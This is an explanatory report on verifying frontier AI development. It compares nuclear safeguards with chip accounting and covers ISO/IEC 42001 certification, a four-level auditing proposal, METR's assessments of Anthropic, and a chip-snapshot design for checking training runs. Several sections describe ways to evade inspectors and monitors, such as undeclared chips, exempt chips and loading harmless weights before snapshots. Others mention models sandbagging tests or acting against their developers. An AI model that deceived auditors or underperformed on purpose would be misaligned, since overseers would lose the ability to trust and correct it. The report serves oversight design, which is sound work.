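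The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. This stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Under its own target, the IAEA should have checked this material within a month. Iran let inspectors into some undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, but not into the bombed ones. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken chain of counts, seals and recordings that lets it rely on earlier measurements. If inspectors returned, they would have to measure the stock again and work out what had happened to any missing material.

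In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA's statute had required this step after the June 2025 finding, but the Board put it off for more than a year to give Iran time to comply, according to a joint Western statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The 2006 referral led to a series of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto Council action, so the Arms Control Association judged a response unlikely in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

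In November, Iran said it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

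The IAEA knew at once that it had lost access and could say exactly how much material it could no longer monitor, but it had no way to get back in. Fifteen months passed between the finding and the referral, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. An AI inspectorate that depended on the Security Council would have the same trouble with any state that a permanent member chose to protect.

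### Chips in place of uranium

Most parts of the nuclear system have a rough equivalent in computing.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI computing |
|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
| Reactor, enrichment plant or store | Data centre |
| Significant quantity | Enough chips, for long enough, to cross the compute threshold |
| Conversion time | Time the diverted chips need to finish the training run |
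| Secret enrichment plant | Undeclared compute, meaning chips or chip use that nobody reported |
| Reports on centrifuge making and exports | Reports from chip factories and exporters |

Counting chips should be easier than counting plutonium, because chips can be numbered individually and an owner can't blame missing ones on measurement error. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 2,900, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. An inspector who picks about 80 of the declared chips at random and looks for them has a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. But an owner could still use many of the tricks in the IAEA's glossary, such as borrowing chips from another site for the day of the inspection, installing dummies, or reporting working chips as scrapped.

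The definition of a significant quantity of chips has to account for how long they run, because a developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. A monthly count would reveal that chips had been diverted for a 100-day or nine-month run well before the run ended, while a yearly count could miss both.

### Where the comparison fails

Counting chips can reveal that some were diverted, but an owner can also break a rule using chips that never leave a declared building. Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days, and even perfect inventories before and after would not detect it. Uranium's enrichment level gives some evidence of its purpose, since a power station doesn't need material enriched to 90%. A chip's hardware gives no similar evidence, because the same chip can train a dangerous model or recommend films, and most of its possible uses are harmless. An inspector therefore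 has to learn something about what the chip computed, which comes much closer to revealing the owner's secrets.

Seals are also less useful for chips than for nuclear material. The IAEA can lock plutonium in a container for a year at little cost to its owner, but a chip earns nothing while it is sealed. Sealing would suit chips that a state had agreed to leave idle, but not those in ordinary use. Inspectors can detect nuclear activity by wiping surfaces with a cloth to collect particles, but a secret data centre leaves no such particles.

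The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model falls as software improves, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is today. If better training methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 29,000 chips would take about 3,600 after three years. The inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold and monitoring more chip owners, most of them doing nothing dangerous. A breach would also be harder to undo. Inspectors who find diverted uranium can put it back under seal, but the owner of a finished model may have copied it many times before inspectors arrive.

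The NPT also does not require its five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out much of the world's frontier AI development.

### Why Baker still finds the model useful

Baker compared the two cases in detail and was cautiously optimistic. He looked at rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, and argued that enough preparation would reduce the main obstacles to a level that governments had managed in nuclear arms control.

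Harmless uses were also an obstacle for nuclear safeguards, which let states keep nuclear power equipment that can also make bomb material. Baker agrees that counting chips is not enough to establish what they compute. His scheme depends on mechanisms built into the chips, which would let inspectors check compliance without reading the owner's data or code. Those mechanisms needed more research when he wrote, and if they don't work, much of his optimism is unfounded. He also suggests adjusting the compute threshold as software methods improve, which is reasonable, but inspectors would still have to monitor a growing number of owners.

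Secrecy and cost seem less serious to Baker. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear missiles were, although the Soviets had earlier refused inspections for fear of spying. By his rough calculations, the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than what states accept for nuclear sites. But Baker wrote before the attacks on Iran, and a government that has seen another state's declared facilities bombed may be slower to hand over a list of its data centres. Such a list would probably add little to what satellites show about the largest data centres, but more to what they show about small ones.

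Baker also points out that the strongest nuclear system, with the Additional Protocol, had no known major failure, while weaker versions had several. That is encouraging, but the record would not include a secret plant that nobody has found. The stronger version exists because governments already had an inspectorate to improve when Iraq's programme came to light. Baker therefore advises developing the chip mechanisms for AI now and setting up a limited system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to.

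## ISO/IEC 42001: the certificates AI companies already hold

Several leading AI developers already hold certificates from outside auditors attesting that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 on how organisations manage their AI work. Certification is voluntary and doesn't involve monitoring the companies' chips. AI has no inspectorate like the IAEA, and these certificates are the closest existing equivalent to the certification half of the scheme.

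### Who writes the standard and who issues the certificate

ISO's members are the national standards bodies of 163 countries. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical equipment, wrote ISO/IEC 42001 through their joint committee on information technology. Private firms do the certifying. They issue certificates under their own names and are responsible for them, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*.

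Accreditation bodies, usually national ones, approve these firms one standard at a time. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, for instance, says the firm is accredited to certify information security but not yet AI management. Accreditation is optional, and ISO notes that a certifier without it may still be reputable. BSI (2026) announced in March that it was the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the American, British and Dutch bodies. BSI is also Britain's member of ISO, so it helps write standards as well as selling certification against them.

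A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for firms that certify management systems. It adds requirements specific to AI, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) mentions competence criteria for certifiers' staff, because the market is new. Amazon, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all gained their first certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out.

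### What the standard requires

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to run some part of its work. A company starts by deciding the scope of its system, which may be only part of its business. Senior managers then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. India adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024).

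The company must assess the risks of its AI systems, including what foreseeable misuse could do to individuals and to society. It writes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. An annex lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risk, such as recording where training data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The company can leave out controls, but it must explain why in writing. Managers approve whatever risk remains. The company must also audit itself at planned intervals and correct the failures it finds.

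Suppose a company decides to release a model only if it refuses at least 95% of requests for help with making a weapon, and the model refuses 96% in the company's test. An auditor can check that the company considered this kind of misuse, ran the test and had the right manager approve the release. If the company skipped the test, the auditor should object. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum refusal rate, so a company whose criterion was 80% could also pass the audit.

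### The audit cycle

Under the general rulebook, a first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. The company must correct any serious failure to meet a requirement, called a major nonconformity, before it can be certified.

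A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter "surveillance" audit and does a fuller one before renewal. It can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. If a company persistently fails to meet the standard, the certifier can suspend the certificate and later withdraw it. The company could still train and sell models, though it might lose customers who wanted to see a certificate.

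### Which developers hold one

AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that it was the first major cloud provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Manfra (2024) announced Google's certificate the next month in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, and Anthropic (2025) announced its own in January 2025. Microsoft's Copilot office assistant received its first certificate in March 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Microsoft named Mastermind as the certifier and later obtained another certificate from the same firm for models on its Azure cloud. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* displays a badge for the standard but gives no date or certifier.

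| Company | Date | Certifier | What the company says it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Schellman | Several services, including Bedrock, which offers AI models to businesses |
| Google Cloud | December 2024 | Not named | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | Its "AI management system" |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | Mastermind | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
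| Microsoft | July 2025 | Mastermind | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | Not given | Not given | Consumer and business AI products and models |

The scopes differ in ways that matter for safety. OpenAI's covers its models and products, and describes the company as both a producer and a provider of AI. The scope in Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* consists of products and doesn't mention Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* tells business customers that they must have their use of Copilot assessed separately.

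A 2026 commentary from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists these companies and IBM as holders. It doesn't mention Meta or xAI.

Some holders have also published their audit results. Copilot's audit in March 2026 found no nonconformities. IBM reported the same for its Granite models, after a process that took less than three months. These results may reflect good management, but they are poor evidence of how demanding the audits are, because companies have little reason to publicize bad results.

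### What Anthropic's certificate shows

Anthropic announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. The certifier, Schellman, had accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, the main American body that accredits certifiers. The certificate therefore means that Schellman examined Anthropic's management of AI against the standard and found that the company had an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, and a working procedure for assessing risks and the effects of its systems on society. If the certificate is still valid, Schellman should have checked each year that this remained true.

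Anthropic also wrote that the framework includes "rigorous testing and monitoring" to verify that its systems behave as intended. The standard requires a developer to evaluate its systems, but against criteria the developer chooses. The certificate therefore doesn't show that Schellman tested any Claude model, or that an independent expert would consider Anthropic's limits strict enough. No one had to re-examine the certificate each time Anthropic released a new model, either.

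The announcement doesn't specify which parts of the company the certificate covers. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the service that lets other companies build on its models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives neither the scope nor the certifier. A customer would need the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available on its Trust Center, to check whether the scope includes training new models or only selling finished ones.

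Certifiers claim little for their certificates. The one EY CertifyPoint (2026) issued to Google's cloud business, which covers quality management rather than AI management, states that it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", because auditors only examine samples.

### Why it would not reveal an undeclared training run

One of the 38 controls requires a company to document the computing resources that each AI system uses. The accompanying guidance suggests recording where those resources are and how much processing they provide. An auditor could learn a lot from such a record.

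But the company writes the record itself and doesn't have to send it to any authority. The auditor has no list of chip sales or rentals to compare it with, so they would probably not notice if the company trained a model on chips it left out of the record. If that training was outside the certificate's scope, the company might not even be in breach of the standard.

### The PIP breast implants

In a well-known case from the medical device industry, a manufacturer deceived its certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that some 300,000 women or more received worldwide. European law required a certifier to approve PIP's quality system, and the company used a German firm, TÜV Rheinland. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use.

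TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling his staff to hide the evidence from the auditors. French regulators uncovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in March 2010, after receiving reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

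A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. Such a check is like comparing a farm's sales of organic grain with the size of its certified fields. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to inspect business records, test the devices or arrive unannounced, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Courts in Germany and France disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

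An AI developer could hide evidence more easily than PIP did. PIP had to move containers of silicone before each visit, while a developer could leave a project out of the files it showed an auditor. Buying or renting thousands of chips would be harder to hide, because the seller or cloud company would have its own records. An AI certifier would need access to those records, and a duty to check them, to avoid TÜV Rheinland's position.

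### The case for starting with process

Defenders of process standards can point out that other industries began with them too. In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury, which was making meals for American astronauts, found that it would have to test most of each batch to be confident that the food was safe. It instead identified the points in production where contamination could occur and controlled them. In 1996 the USDA made this method compulsory for meat and poultry plants.

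The argument applies well to AI. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the requests that users might make of a model, and the developer may replace the model within months. A good procedure for assessing risk carries over to the next model. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a British company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that it is hard for rigid laws such as the EU AI Act to keep up with the technology, while standards had given his company a structure for managing risk.

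However, food and medical regulators required tests of products as well as checks on processes. The 1996 meat rule also set limits for salmonella, and government inspectors tested the meat. After the PIP scandal, the EU required certifiers of higher-risk medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the salmonella limit. The records that companies already keep to meet the standard could make it easier for regulators to add such a limit, but a certificate could also reassure customers and politicians that the problem is under control. CEPA already calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark".

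### Standards for frontier models

Standards bodies have started work on requirements for the most capable models. In June 2026, ANSI, the American member of ISO, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to join a project run by INCITS, a committee it accredits (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). The project aims to write a framework for managing risks to public safety and security from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A risk-management framework could leave developers to set their own limits, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

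ISO and IEC are also considering a testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed. According to Indiplomacy (2026), it covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It would apply to generative AI in general, not only frontier models. Even without a pass mark, a shared method would make developers' results easier to compare.

European standards bodies adopted a quality-management standard in July 2026 to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, but it is for providers of "high-risk" AI applications, such as hiring tools, not frontier models as such. The developers may also write their own rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

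## Frontier AI auditing: four levels of assurance

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can approve how a company manages its AI work without testing any of its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much deeper examination for frontier developers. Auditors would test models, read internal records and interview staff to check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and whether it meets the relevant standards. The most thorough audits would also include compute monitoring, to determine what the company's chips had been used for.

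Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models. Those organisations would probably get more work if audits became common, which is a reason to read the case for auditing with some care. But the paper also lists what auditors would miss at every level.

### What an auditor would examine

The audits would cover four kinds of risk. People might misuse a model, for example to attack computer systems. A model might do something harmful that nobody intended, such as deleting important files. Thieves might steal a model or its users' data. A relationship with a chatbot might also harm people, for instance if they become emotionally dependent on it.

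Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can be misleading. A developer usually has many versions of its models, including internal ones with fewer restrictions than the public product. An auditor might spend a month on the public chatbot, find that its safeguards work well, and learn nothing about a more capable model that the company's engineers could be using without those safeguards.

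Results also go out of date quickly. A company can change how a system behaves without retraining the model, by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. The paper therefore proposes certificates that specify the model version and settings they cover and lapse when these change significantly. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to count as significant. If the rule were too strict, a developer that updates its products every week might hardly ever hold a valid certificate.

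Auditors would judge a company against its own safety policies, the law and good industry practice. The paper acknowledges that current laws contain few specific safety requirements and generally only tell companies to have a policy. Much would therefore depend on rules the company wrote for itself, as with ISO/IEC 42001. The level of an audit indicates how far outsiders can trust its findings, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

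### The four levels

The paper calls its levels AI Assurance Levels. The table gives the paper's estimates from January 2026. The costs were very uncertain, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on large investments beginning soon.

| Level | Duration | When it might be feasible | Rough cost | Evidence about computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited assurance) | A few weeks to a few months | Already feasible | $300,000–$600,000 | The company's word |
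| 2 (moderate) | Months | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more | Records of how the company allocated its chips |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year | A full account of chip use, with cryptographic evidence |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year | Checks on the chips themselves and unannounced inspections |

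At level 1, a small team examines one AI system. It can send requests to several versions of the model, switch safety filters on and off, and read the reasoning the model writes before answering. The company provides an organisation chart, some internal documents and written statements about how it trained the model. The team runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, tries to get round the safeguards, and interviews a few key staff. It should find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and safeguards that fail in basic ways. It may miss abilities that take unusual skill to draw out, and it can't tell whether staff follow the documents it reads.

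Level 2 auditors look at one or more systems and at the company's wider practices. They get partial access to the models' internal workings, samples of training logs, and records of past incidents and release decisions. They also read the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and verify most or all of the claims in them. They repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described and reported both good and bad results. They look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

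Suppose a company's policy requires a security review before each release. A level 1 auditor would read the policy, while a level 2 auditor would ask for the record of the last review and question the people who took part. The level 2 audit should expose carelessness in the areas the auditors sample, but not elsewhere in the company.

At level 3, a lead auditor works with the company for several years, helped by other accredited auditors. The auditors can inspect every model in full, question anyone relevant, and review major training runs and releases as they happen. Automated systems alert them when a model's behaviour changes. They should uncover most concealment, though a company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with its suppliers.

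Level 4 is for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where auditors must assume that a well-resourced company or government is trying hard to cheat. Several independently selected teams would have full access to the organisation and could inspect its buildings at short notice. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography they relied on.

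A shortage of skilled people is likely to be a bigger obstacle than money, at least at the lower levels. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 2.9 million chip-days for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $140 million, so a $1 million audit would add less than 1%. But Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. The nonprofit METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff.

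### Accounting for the chips

A level 2 auditor sees records of how the company divided its computing between projects, and may find a large project that nobody mentioned in the interviews. But the company produced the records, and the auditor has to trust much of what they contain.

Level 3 requires compute accounting, which means tracking the use of computing power closely enough to limit how much could have gone into undisclosed work. The calculation resembles the IAEA's sum for plutonium:

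unexplained chip time = chip time available − chip time with a verified use.

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s. Over 100 days the chips provide 10 million chip-days, and the auditors verify what happened in 9.6 million of them. In the other 400,000 chip-days, chips running at 40% of their top speed could have performed about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditors can therefore rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in that time, but not one of 10^25. To rule out the smaller run, they would have to account for more than 97% of the chip-days, and they could count a chip as idle only if they had evidence that it was.

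The result can be no more reliable than the list of chips and the descriptions of what they did. A company might record a training run as work for customers, so Level 3 calls for cryptographic evidence such as proof of training, a way of showing that a particular training process produced a particular model. Chips rented through a subsidiary might still appear only in the compute provider's records, which a developer has no power to open unless it is the customer.

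At level 4, auditors would check the hardware directly. They would use hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report of what it is and what software it is running, so they don't have to rely on the company's logs. They would also destroy some chips in testing to check whether anyone had altered them. Unannounced inspections would give the company less time to hide machines. Together these methods should reveal even fairly small hidden training runs.

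Some serious breaches use almost no computing. An engineer can disable a safety feature in moments, and a thief can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper proposes rewards for whistleblowers partly for this reason.

### Why levels 1 and 2 cannot rule out deception

Financial auditors distinguish error, which is unintentional, from fraud. Brundage and colleagues think audits at levels 1 and 2 can find errors but are much less likely to find fraud, because the auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

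An auditor can't easily tell whether the company has disclosed everything. If a company lists 20 models and ten of them have a fault, an auditor who examines five at random has a 98% chance of picking at least one faulty model. But the auditor can't pick a model that the company left off the list, and inspectors in Iraq missed undeclared nuclear sites in the same way. A level 2 auditor might notice that a document contradicts an interview, but a company that planned its deception carefully could keep its story consistent for a few months.

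Level 3 auditors have an advantage here because they can look wherever they like, and because their account of the chips limits how large a hidden project could be. The paper says that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors do.

An unfavourable conclusion would not in itself stop a company from releasing a model. The hope in *Frontier AI Auditing* is that customers and insurers would press companies to pass. The paper also calls for governments to require audits before buying AI for areas such as health and defence. It discusses a legal duty for developers above some threshold, but doesn't recommend a specific law. Without such a duty, a developer that sold nothing to governments and cared little about its reputation could ignore a bad audit.

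### Who pays the auditors and who checks them

Like organic certifiers, AI auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company whose auditor failed to stop a huge accounting fraud, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They would forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but recognise that this is not enough. An auditor paid the same for a harsh report may still worry about not being rehired or losing access to the next model.

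Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Regulators could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. There is little evidence on how well these options work, so the paper doesn't choose between them, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. At level 3, it would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. That limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI. A firm that audited only frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need seven clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

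Companies can also shop around for a lenient auditor, which is easy when each contract is private and the public may not learn who did the work. The paper recommends standard contract terms, on matters such as access and the right to publish, so that a company can't negotiate an easier audit.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and some still own shares. Lead auditors could not hold a direct stake in the company they audit, and others on the team would have to disclose theirs. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. If long waits left too few experts, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This seems a sensible compromise, although a lead auditor would find it hard to question the work of a former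 employee who knew much more.

The paper also proposes accrediting auditors, with a basic qualification and additional ones for specialities such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron and other scandals to oversee the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could pay staff more than the government does. It would write standards, subject to government approval, and inspect auditors' work, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat it. It could fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To limit industry influence, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

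The paper notes that conflicts of interest persist in accounting despite the PCAOB, and that the public still tends to believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. AI auditors could easily face the same misunderstanding, especially if companies advertised a level 1 audit without explaining how little it covers.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR has done some of the audits that come closest to this proposal. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first level 1 audits. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, and gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its case. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

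METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* then assessed the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. An audit of public products alone could have missed those models.

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research for not adequately supporting its own conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had cited a survey about model use whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence.

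METR staff spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic, starting in August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

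In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) called the arrangement "employee-like access". It said the company had also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators under that autumn's White House accord. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reported that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

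#### The finding

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and prepare safeguards. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

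The main evidence was an index of test results, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this too.

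METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about this risk in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have found it much harder to reach that view.

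#### The redactions

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

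Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers can't judge whether it removed more than it needed to. This is a particular problem because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, and other experts might have read it differently.

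The terms that Anthropic announced in October gave it narrower redaction rights than those METR described in November. Сизов reported that Anthropic could not veto publication and could require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, and letting an arbitrator settle disputes about what to publish. A regulator could then check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

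#### Was METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (September 2026) argued that it was not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with similarly close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke METR's access at any time.

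METR's published criticisms of Anthropic in May and November are evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company does. It also avoided the usual problem of taking fees from the company it was assessing. But it still needs developers' cooperation, and it acknowledges receiving access and free use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The strongest objection seems to be that developers can revoke this access. A bank can't send its examiners away because it dislikes their findings, and the comparison with banking will be weak until AI auditors have similar legal protection.

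#### Has anyone reached level 2 or 3?

It is unclear whether anyone has completed a level 2 audit, although Brundage and colleagues expected one to be feasible by mid-2026. METR's work at Anthropic had several of the features they describe, including months of access, interviews and data on training compute. But the November assessment was mainly about the speed of AI progress, and the compute data helped METR study that rather than account for every chip. A full level 2 audit would also examine safeguards, security and release decisions, and would check that the models examined matched those in use.

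No one could have completed a level 3 engagement by the end of 2026. Such an engagement lasts several years, and the paper found that frontier AI auditing, as it defined the term, did not yet exist in December 2025.

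## Shavit's 2023 design for checking training runs through chips

A level 3 auditor has to establish what a company's chips did without relying on the company's word. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, set out the first detailed design for getting that evidence from the chips themselves. He proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of whatever they were training. Developers would keep records from which they could prove how each fingerprint arose, and governments would track who owned each chip so that nobody could train on untracked chips. He also listed the problems that must be solved before the system can be built, and several are still open.

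### The inspector, the developer and the rule

The design has an inspector, who may work for a national regulator or an international body, and a developer, which may be a company or a government. Shavit assumes that the developer might want to break a rule about large training runs, but only if it can still appear to comply. He leaves it to governments to write the rule.

A rule could cap the total training compute, or forbid certain training data, such as code for breaking into computers. It could also depend on how the trained model performs. For example, a model trained to write code using more than a certain number of FLOP might not be allowed to exceed a set score on a hacking test. Governments could require approval before the riskiest runs, and a safety certificate could serve as that approval.

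The design detects breaches but relies on others to punish them. A national regulator could impose civil or criminal penalties. A government that signed an international agreement could stop cooperating at any time, though Shavit argues that inspectors should treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

### What the chip would record

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across chips, and each chip updates its own portion at every step of training. Each chip's memory therefore always contains an up-to-date piece of the model.

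Under the design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments and copy those weights to the developer's own storage. It would also compute a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any digit of them changes. The chip would keep the hash for the inspector or send it to a server the inspector trusts. If the inspector later asked for the weights behind a hash, the developer could not substitute others, because they would produce a different hash.

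Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. They should also be rare, since thousands of other chips may have to wait while one pauses. Shavit's calculations assume that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average.

An inspector would visit a random sample of chips, or have them delivered to a neutral site. She would check each serial number to confirm that the owner hasn't secretly resold the chip, then read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

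The firmware needs some way to find the weights, because different programs keep them in different parts of memory. It also can't easily distinguish training a model from other work, such as simulating the climate. Shavit concluded that until someone solved this, owners would have to be able to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. This is a large concession, because a developer who wanted to cheat would train on the exempt chips.

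### Proof of learning

A snapshot is millions of unlabelled numbers. To explain it, the developer would have to produce a record of the training run, including the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and copies of the whole model saved during training. The inspector would then need to check that the record is genuine. Repeating the entire run would do this, but it would take as much computation as the original.

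*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed a check that takes less computation, though its purpose was to let the real owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it. During training, the owner saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every *k* steps. The owner also records which data the model saw between checkpoints and stores hashes of those data, so that nobody can swap the data later.

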